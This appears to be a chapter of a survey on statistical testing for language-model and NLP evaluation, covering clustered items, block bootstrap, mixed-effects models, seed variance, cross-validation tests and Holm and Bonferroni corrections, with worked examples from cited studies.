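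The families range from 3 to 18 tasks. Their average size is 9.7, but the term $\sum_c m_c^2/n$ is 11.6. If the correlation were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.1, compared with 2.7 for families of equal size.

The test assumes that the families are independent, which may not be true for every pair of models. Some tasks require creating a new configuration and others require repairing a broken one, and six families contain only one of these types. GPT-5.6-Terra beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on new configurations, by 59.1% to 42.4%, but lost on repairs, by 80.0% to 88.6%. When these two models are compared, the same model will therefore tend to do better on families of the same type. A researcher could treat the two types as a fixed part of the benchmark, but not as a random sample of types, because two clusters are far too few for a test.

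### Clustered standard errors

The t-test can also allow for clusters if the researcher replaces its standard error. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i (d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

where $d_{i,c}$ is the score difference on item $i$ of cluster $c$. The form on the right shows how to compute it: add up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, square each total and sum the squares. Apart from the subtraction of $\bar d$, this is the spread that comes from swapping whole clusters, so the two methods should agree closely when there are many clusters.

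The clusters must be independent draws from a population of clusters, but the formula allows any pattern of correlation within them. The result is close to the ordinary standard error if the differences within each cluster are uncorrelated, and a cluster counts as one observation if the differences within it are identical.

The choice between methods matters a great deal when there are few clusters. In an earlier example, system A wins all four responses in each of four sentences, and B wins all four in a fifth. The mean difference is 0.6, and the deviations from it sum to 1.6 in each of the first four sentences and −6.4 in the last, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{4 \times 1.6^2 + 6.4^2}/20 = 0.358$.

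| Method | Gap in standard errors | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on 20 responses | 3.27 | 0.004 |
| Clustered standard error, normal curve | 1.68 | 0.09 |
| Paired t-test on five sentence means | 1.50 | 0.21 |
| Swapping whole sentences | – | 0.375 |

The clustered standard error gives a lower p-value than the t-test on sentence means because its formula divides by the number of clusters, $k$, rather than $k-1$, and because the normal curve does not account for uncertainty in the estimated standard error. If the clusters are of equal size and their means are normally distributed, a nominal 5% test that uses this formula and the 1.96 threshold will reject a true null hypothesis 15% of the time with 5 clusters, 10% with 10 and 6% with 50.

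To correct for this, the researcher can multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ and use the t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With clusters of equal size, this is exactly a paired t-test on the cluster means. The correction makes almost no difference on the reading-comprehension sets Miller examined, which have hundreds of passages.

Clusters of very unequal size cause a different problem. A cluster that contains most of the items largely determines $\bar d$, so its deviation from $\bar d$ will be small even if its score is far from the true mean. The formula can then give a standard error that is much too low, and the usual correction for a small number of clusters won't fix it.

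Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Miller warns against computing one standard error from all the answers as if each were a separate item. A simpler approach is to average the answers to each question and use the averages as the item scores.

### The block bootstrap

A researcher can use the *block bootstrap* to get a confidence interval for a corpus-level metric. It resamples like the bootstrap-shift test but draws whole clusters instead of single items, and the spread of the resampled gaps gives the interval. The clusters must be independent and numerous enough to represent the population.

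Zhu (2020) proposed the method for comparing NLP systems in a University of Washington master's thesis, *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*. Only one of the thesis's four case studies uses the method. Of the other three, two use simulated data with independent items, and one compares two systems that divide sentences into phrases. That comparison treats 49,389 words as independent, although Zhu acknowledges that neighbouring words are not.

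The remaining study compares two Czech–English translation systems on 3,005 sentences from 113 news articles. Their mean sentence-level BLEU scores were 0.249 and 0.263. The block bootstrap showed, with 95% one-sided confidence, that the first system scored at least 0.010 lower. The paired t-test, the Wilcoxon test and a sign-flip test on single sentences also gave significant results. Because the gap was large enough for every test to detect, the study can't show whether ignoring which article each sentence came from would cause false positives.

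Zhu points out two flaws in the analysis. First, the bootstrap divided each resampled gap by a standard error that did not account for the grouping of sentences into articles. Drawing whole articles still widens the spread of the resulting ratios, and therefore the interval, but the interval is somewhat less accurate than it would be with a correct standard error. Second, and more seriously, the power simulation drew single sentences instead of articles. This removed most of the dependence that the method was meant to handle, so the power estimates are of little use for clustered data.

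Liu and Peng (2019) had introduced the same idea for speech recognition a year earlier, in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. They simulated two systems with true word error rates of 10.0% and 9.5%. Each simulated test set had 3,000 recordings of 100 words each, grouped into blocks with correlated errors. They computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference in word error rate on 1,000 test sets per setting and counted how many contained the true difference. The share that missed it is the false-positive rate of a 5% test whose null hypothesis is that the difference equals its true value.

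| Recordings per block | Correlation | Missed by ordinary bootstrap | Predicted by the design effect | Missed by block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.3% | 7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13.8% | 14% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 23.1% | 22% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 21.9% | 21% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 0.2 | 45.6% | 45% | 5.3% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 58.8% | 58% | 4.1% |

The measured rates are very close to those from the formula, and the block bootstrap returns them to about 5%. The simulation had at least 100 blocks of equal size, and the analysis used the same blocks that generated the data. The results therefore show that the method works under good conditions, but not how well it works when there are only a few blocks of unequal size or when the analysis uses the wrong blocks.

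Liu and Peng also compared two real speech-recognition systems. On 13,987 recordings from 235 conversations, using blocks raised the standard error of the difference from 0.074 to 0.116 percentage points. On 25,741 recordings from meetings, divided into 135 blocks by speaker and meeting, it rose from 0.067 to 0.153. The variance was about 2.5 times as large for the conversations and 5.2 times as large for the meetings. If the blocks were of equal size, correlations within blocks of only about 0.02 would be enough to produce these increases, because the average block had 60 recordings in the conversations and 191 in the meetings. The differences between the systems, 1.47 points on the conversations and 1.80 on the meetings, remained clearly significant, but a difference of 0.2 points on the meetings would have gone from 3.0 standard errors to 1.3.

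Very few studies measure false-positive rates on clustered language data. The closest available is this simulation, which used artificial error counts. Li and Ni's checks used real benchmarks but don't measure the effect of clustering, because shuffling the models' names separately on each question removed any dependence between questions. A researcher could adapt their method by shuffling the names once per passage and then running an ordinary item-level test. The null hypothesis would be true and the real dependence would remain, so the share of significant results over many shuffles would estimate that test's false-positive rate.

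With few clusters, the block bootstrap understates the variance by the same factor of $(k-1)/k$ as the clustered standard error. With three clusters of equal size, a 95% percentile interval for the mean always runs from the lowest cluster mean to the highest, because the chance of drawing the lowest cluster all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% the interval leaves out at each end. The interval therefore excludes zero whenever all three clusters favour the same system, which happens 25% of the time if each is equally likely to favour either. *Commutator Memory* (2026), which has three clusters per comparison, presents its bootstrap intervals as descriptive for this reason.

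Twenty clusters may still be too few when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to 20 items, with 84 answers per item. For one effect on harmful answers, a large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025 and a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. In some resamples, harmful answers were so rare that the standard error became unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result, but the evidence for this effect is weak because its significance depends on the choice of method.

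Accounting for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models using 1,200 pairwise comparisons of their research proposals, six for each of 200 research contexts. Resampling whole contexts widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. Chandrahas's evalci library supports this kind of resampling for grouped items and repeated answers.

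### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model divides the variation in scores among several sources and estimates the size of each. For clustered questions, Mandujano Reyes extends the formula for item scores given in the first section with a term $u_c$, the easiness of cluster $c$:

$$s_{i,c,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_{i,c} + u_c + \gamma_{i,c,m}$$

As before, $\alpha_m$ is the strength of model $m$ and $\gamma_{i,c,m}$ is the remaining noise, but $\delta_{i,c}$ is now how easy a question is relative to its cluster. The cluster and question terms are random, which means the analysis treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates their variances.

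The question term is easy to leave out by mistake, as Mandujano Reyes describes doing. The data were six models' answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose 14 subjects served as the clusters. With only the cluster term, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question term reduced it to 0.0130, close to the paired standard error of 0.0128. Omitting the question term reduced precision as much as discarding about a third of the questions would, because the analysis then treated the difficulty of each question as separate noise for each model, much as a two-sample t-test does.

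Even the full model doesn't allow for correlated differences. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives

$$d_{i,c} = \alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma_{i,c,A} - \gamma_{i,c,B}$$

$u_c$ and $\delta_{i,c}$ have dropped out, and the noise terms are independent, so the model implies that $\rho$ is zero. Mandujano Reyes describes Miller's clustered formula for differences as a special case of this approach, but the two agree only if the differences within a cluster are uncorrelated, in which case the comparison needs no correction for clustering.

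The missing piece is a term for each model's own strength on each cluster, $v_{c,m}$. If its variance is $\omega^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_\gamma^2$, the score differences have a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\sigma_\gamma^2}$$

A researcher can add this term as `(1 | cluster:model)` in lme4, the R package Mandujano Reyes uses. The clusters still have to be independent. The analysis also assumes that any two items in a cluster are equally correlated, which clustered standard errors don't require.

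With few clusters, the estimate of $\omega^2$ is unreliable and can be zero even when the true value isn't. The software then treats the differences as independent. Mandujano Reyes met a similar problem in a simulation with weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, where the estimated variances of the fitted model's random terms were zero, so the model showed no clustering. Researchers should therefore check the estimated variances before relying on the standard error.

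When clusters differ in size, including $v_{c,m}$ can change the quantity that the model estimates. The model gives less weight to each item in a large cluster, because those items provide overlapping information. If $\omega^2$ is large, a passage with 3 questions counts almost as much as one with 30. The estimated difference between systems may then not match the gap in their reported scores, particularly if one system does better on the passages with many questions.

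### Deciding what counts as a cluster

All four methods rely on the researcher's choice of clusters. If the clusters are too small, some dependence remains between them. For example, grouping sentences by paragraph is not enough if one system has an advantage throughout an article. Larger clusters reduce this risk, but there are fewer of them, so the test loses power and any large-sample approximation gets worse.

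The natural groups are not always obvious. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, warn that identifying the groups by judgement can make the conclusions subjective, and they propose estimating the groups from the data. In economics, *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) also estimates the groups, then treats them as the true ones and applies the sign-change test to the results from each. Where documents, passages or speakers already define the groups, it is simpler to use those. Choosing the groups before looking at the results prevents a researcher from trying several groupings and reporting the one with the smallest p-value.

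Subject categories are a harder case. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters when comparing adjacent models in its top ten. The design effect on the score differences had a median of 1.88, but was 6.7 and 31.5 for two pairs of models. Subjects contain about 860 questions on average, so a within-subject correlation below 0.04 can produce a design effect of 31.5. Accounting for this clustering raised the number of gaps too small to detect with 80% power from four out of nine to six.

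Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. If the claim is about new questions in the same 14 subjects, the subjects are fixed, and a model's advantage in law or chemistry is part of the average being estimated. The ordinary paired standard error is then adequate if the questions within each subject are independent, and may be slightly too large. If the claim is about knowledge in general, including subjects outside the benchmark, the choice of subjects adds random variation, and the 12,032 questions form only 14 independent clusters.

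## Training runs, cross-validation folds and many systems

A test over items compares two fixed sets of outputs. If each system comes from a single training run, a significant result is evidence that one trained model is better than the other on similar items. It is much weaker evidence that one training method is better, because retraining either system with a new seed might reverse the result.

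*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells a machine for classifying blood cells installs one trained classifier, so it needs to know which trained classifier is more accurate. A company whose email program learns to filter each user's junk mail needs to know which learning algorithm is better, because the algorithm will run again for every user. A test of learning algorithms has to allow for the choice of training data and the randomness inside the algorithm, as well as the choice of test items. Dietterich points out that this requires training each system several times.

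### How much training runs vary

In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) measured this variation in the translation systems of the time. An optimizer set the weights of each system's components, and because its search was partly random, different runs settled on different weights. Clark and colleagues compared a baseline with an improved system, running the optimizer 300 times per system for Chinese–English and 50 times for German–English. They then applied the randomization test to single runs.

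| | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Mean BLEU, baseline and improved system | 48.4 and 49.9 | 18.5 and 18.7 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| p-value, high-scoring baseline run and low-scoring improved run | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| p-value, median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| p-value, low-scoring baseline run and high-scoring improved run | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

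The methods and test sets were the same in every row, so the p-value depended heavily on which runs a researcher happened to get. If the run scores are roughly normal, a single run of the improved German–English system would score below a baseline run about one time in five.

Translation systems no longer work this way, but current models also vary between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or the training recipe. The model did not answer in the requested form on 41% of items in the low-scoring run, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

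The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. From this, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that it would take about 11 runs per method to detect a 6.3-point difference with 90% power, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference. These numbers are rough, because three runs give a very imprecise standard deviation. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* that with three runs, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate, or from 2.3 to 28 points here.

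The amount of variation also depends on the task. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten training runs of RoBERTa, a small language model, on each of several datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 13.9 points on one dataset and 2.2 on another. The paper's significance tests between models used only one run of RoBERTa. Wang applied item-level tests to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than expected by chance on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. Researchers therefore can't assume that seed variation is negligible or borrow an estimate from another task.

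### Repeated answers from one model

Randomness in a language model's answers causes less trouble for a test over items than randomness from the training seed. It affects each item separately, so it adds to the spread of the score differences, which the test takes into account. A training seed can shift the scores on many items together, and the spread doesn't reveal that shift.

Random variation in a model's answers still makes single scores unreliable on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. The smallest set, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure can't be right for AIME'24, because the standard deviation of a score on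 30 independently answered problems is at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. It may be the range between the highest and lowest runs.

Several papers claimed that further training improved one small model, but the gains fell within the spread of scores from that model's repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs may differ on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

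Averaging can make a test much more powerful. Wang compared two versions of a model during training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's scores over five consecutive saved copies of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. But all five copies came from the same training run, so the larger figure doesn't measure how the results would change with a new seed.

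### Testing over runs and items together

Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods $R$ times and scores every run on the same $n$ items. If the runs are independent and both methods vary equally, the gap between the methods' mean scores has a variance of

$$\frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nR}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across items, of the difference between the methods' scores averaged over many runs, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of a run's overall ability, and $\sigma^2$ is the remaining noise in a single score. Adding items reduces the first and third terms but not the second. If $\tau$ is 1 point and each method has only one run, the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points, so even with an unlimited test set the gap would have to be about 2.8 points to be significant.

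The 5,000 score differences from five runs on 1,000 items are not independent, because they come from only 1,000 distinct items and five distinct runs. Treating them as independent amounts to dividing all the variances by $nR$. The table shows the consequences when $\omega^2$ is 0.06, $\sigma^2$ is 0.05 and $\tau$ is 1 point. A false positive here means finding a difference between two methods that are equally good over all possible runs and items.

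| Analysis | Estimated standard error | True standard error | False-positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per method, paired t-test over items | 1.26 | 1.90 | 19% |
| Five runs, all 5,000 differences pooled | 0.57 | 1.10 | 31% |
| Five runs, averaged on each item before a paired t-test | 0.89 | 1.10 | 11% |
| Five runs, two-sample t-test on the run scores | 0.77 | 1.10 | 14% |

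Pooling is worse than using a single run of each method because it reduces the estimated standard error more than the true one. The test on item averages leaves out the variation between runs, and the test on run scores leaves out the variation due to the choice of items.

A simple remedy is to add the squares of the last two standard errors and take the square root:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{runs}}^2}$$

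This counts the noise term $2\sigma^2/(nR)$ twice, so the result is slightly too large (1.18 points in the example instead of 1.10). With only a few runs, the threshold should come from a t distribution with few degrees of freedom, because $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{runs}}$ is itself uncertain. A mixed-effects model with terms for runs and items is an alternative.

Pant and colleagues trained three language models three times each and scored them on 1,000 items with chrF++, a metric based on matching characters and words. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B differed by only 0.09 points. The item-level interval for this difference ran from −0.50 to 0.31, which implies a standard error of about 0.21. The scores of the separate runs give a standard error of 0.71. Combining the two gives 0.74, more than three times the item-level standard error.

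The third model, Gemma-2-2B, scored about 1.5 points lower than the other two. Item-level intervals excluded zero for both gaps, but intervals based on the run scores did not. The item-level intervals are evidence that these three copies of Gemma are worse. With only three runs per model, there is weaker evidence that the training recipe produces worse results with Gemma, at least on this metric.

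A randomization test can also shuffle whole runs between the methods. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 0.10. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways, and the minimum p-value is about 0.008. Shuffling runs this way treats the test items as fixed.

Clark and colleagues instead included several runs of each system in one randomization test and exchanged only translations of the same sentence. In simulations with five runs per system, 95% of the p-values were between 0.001 and 0.034 for Chinese–English, but between 0.001 and 0.38 for German–English. They recommend at least three runs, and more for subtle improvements. More runs bring each system's average closer to its long-run value. But shuffling individual sentences can't reproduce a shift that affects a whole run, so the p-value still doesn't reflect most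 of the variation between runs.

### Cross-validation

Researchers with little labelled data often use cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, or folds, train a system on nine of them and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every fold has been the test set once. To compare two systems, a paired t-test on the ten differences between their fold scores seems natural, because each system is trained ten times and tested on ten separate test sets.

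The training sets overlap heavily, however. Any two share eight folds, or 89% of their data. If that shared data happens to suit one method, that method will tend to do better in every fold. Repeated random splits have a further problem because their test sets overlap as well.

Dietterich measured false-positive rates in simulations and with real learning algorithms. The rate was "very bad" for the t-test on repeated random splits and "consistently elevated" for the t-test on ten cross-validation folds. The ten-fold test also had the most power, as expected of a test that rejects too often.

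The size of the problem depends on the correlation between splits. Suppose there are $J$ splits, each difference in scores has variance $\sigma_s^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. Their mean and their sample variance $S^2$ then satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \sigma_s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad \mathrm{E}[S^2] = \sigma_s^2(1-\rho)$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

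$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathrm{E}[S^2]$$

The ordinary t-test uses only the $1/J$. The researcher can't estimate $\rho$ from the split scores, because a positive correlation makes the scores look more alike, just as a smaller variance would. The *corrected resampled t-test* assumes a value instead. If each split has $n_1$ training items and $n_2$ test items, it sets $\rho = n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which gives

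$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2}}$$

with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. The assumed $\rho$ is the average share of test items that two random splits have in common. This would be the right correlation if the choice of training data made no difference to the trained systems, so the correction is an approximation.

With 30 random splits that each hold out a third of the data, $1/J$ is 0.033 and $n_2/n_1$ is 0.5. The corrected variance is therefore 16 times the ordinary one. If the assumed correlation is right, the ordinary t-test has a false-positive rate of about 61%. More splits increase this rate, because $1/J$ shrinks while the true variance barely changes.

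For ten-fold cross-validation, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of about 15% for the ordinary test. The formula is less justified here, because the folds share no test items and all of the correlation comes from the training data.

Dietterich's own proposal was the 5×2 cross-validation test. The researcher splits the data in half at random, trains on each half and tests on the other, and does this five times. If $d_{j,1}$ and $d_{j,2}$ are the two differences from repetition $j$, and $s_j^2$ is their sample variance, the statistic is

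$$t = \frac{d_{1,1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j^2}}$$

with 5 degrees of freedom. The two training sets within a repetition don't overlap, so each $s_j^2$ is a better estimate of the variance. The numerator is a single difference, because the average of all ten would bring back the correlation between repetitions. Dietterich recommends this test for algorithms that a researcher can afford to run ten times, and McNemar's test for those that can run only once. McNemar's test is a test over items, so it should be used only when the variation between training runs is likely to be small.

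### Why shuffling the folds doesn't help

A randomization test that swaps the two systems' scores fold by fold doesn't avoid these problems, even though it doesn't assume normal scores. The folds are not independent, so the shuffled gaps vary too little, just as they do when a researcher swaps clustered items one by one. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the true variance is 1.9 times the shuffled variance, and the false-positive rate is again about 15%.

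Another approach is to join the predictions from all the folds and swap them between the two systems item by item. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, did this with 10,000 shuffles per comparison. They used 900 Reddit comments to compare models fine-tuned in five-fold cross-validation with language models that had no training on the task. The method works well for two models without task training, since their outputs don't depend on the folds. But each fine-tuned model labelled all 180 comments in its fold, so an unusually good or bad training run affects 180 items together. The test compares these five trained copies with the other model and doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the copies were retrained.

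Lee and colleagues also ran Wilcoxon tests on the scores from the five folds. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with five folds is 0.0625, so no difference, however large, could be significant at the 5% level in those tests.

### Comparing many systems

A benchmark with 15 systems has $15 \times 14/2 = 105$ pairs. If a researcher tests $k$ pairs of equally good systems at level $\alpha$ and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

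$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

Riezler and Maxwell used this formula to warn that 105 comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive with probability 0.9954. That figure is too high, because the tests are not independent. A system that happens to do well on the test set will tend to beat several others at once, so false positives come in groups. For 15 equally good systems with equally variable and equally correlated scores, the probability of at least one false positive on a large test set is about 82%.

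Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The table shows how often each procedure found at least one difference.

| Procedure | Family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
| Six paired tests at the 5% level | 19.2% |
| Six paired tests with Bonferroni correction | 4.2% |
| One repeated-measures analysis of variance | 5.2% |

The formula for independent tests gives 26.5% for six comparisons. Mandujano Reyes attributes the lower rate to correlation between the tests, and theory for four equally good models predicts about 20%.

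The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs a p-value below $0.05/6 = 0.0083$. Analysis of variance uses one test of whether all four means are equal. It compares the variation between the models' means with the variation left after removing each question's difficulty. A significant result is evidence that some models differ, but it doesn't identify which ones.

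Uncorrected paired tests are not safe even after a significant analysis of variance. If three models are equally good and a fourth is much worse, the overall test will almost always be significant, and the three uncorrected tests among the equal models will produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time.

### The Holm procedure

The Holm procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. For $m$ comparisons:

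1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$. If it is larger, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise, declare that difference significant and compare the next p-value with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the one after that with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all the remaining ones are not significant.

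To see why this works, suppose that $m_0$ of the $m$ comparisons are between equally good systems. Before its first false positive, the procedure can have rejected at most $m-m_0$ null hypotheses, one for each real difference, so the threshold at that point is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ p-values is this small is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$. The comparisons don't have to be independent, but each p-value has to be valid, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix p-values that ignore dependence between items or training runs.

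Mandujano Reyes applied both corrections to the MMLU-Pro comparison of six models from the previous section. Five of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05:

| Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | Yes |
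| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | No |
| Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | – | No |

The same three pairs still differed significantly after the Bonferroni correction. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had the highest accuracy, but it led the second-place model by only 1.3 points (p = 0.30). The data therefore support a few claims about models far apart in the ranking, but not the full order.

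The choice of correction can matter in a close case. When Mandujano Reyes used a mixed-effects model instead of paired tests, the p-value for the third pair rose to 0.0034. This is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, but it would be significant under Holm, where the third threshold is 0.0038.

Some papers report adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. Under Holm's method, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match it. In one of the 17 comparisons Lee and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored below a 70-billion-parameter one with a p-value of 0.014. The adjusted value was 0.128, so the difference was no longer significant.

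The number of comparisons should include all those that could have produced a reported finding. A researcher who tries 20 variants of a system and reports only the best has made 20 comparisons. Choosing the best of several training runs has a similar effect. If run scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's mean, so comparing it with a single baseline run would favour the new method even if the two methods were equally good.

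Stricter thresholds also require more shuffles in a randomization test. With 105 pairs, the first Holm threshold is $0.05/105 = 0.00048$. A test needs at least 2,099 shuffles to produce a p-value this low, and about 210,000 to estimate it with a typical error of 10%. With 10,000 shuffles, the typical error would be 46%. For the 15 pairs in the MMLU-Pro comparison, 299 shuffles are enough to reach the first threshold, and about 30,000 give a typical error of 10%.
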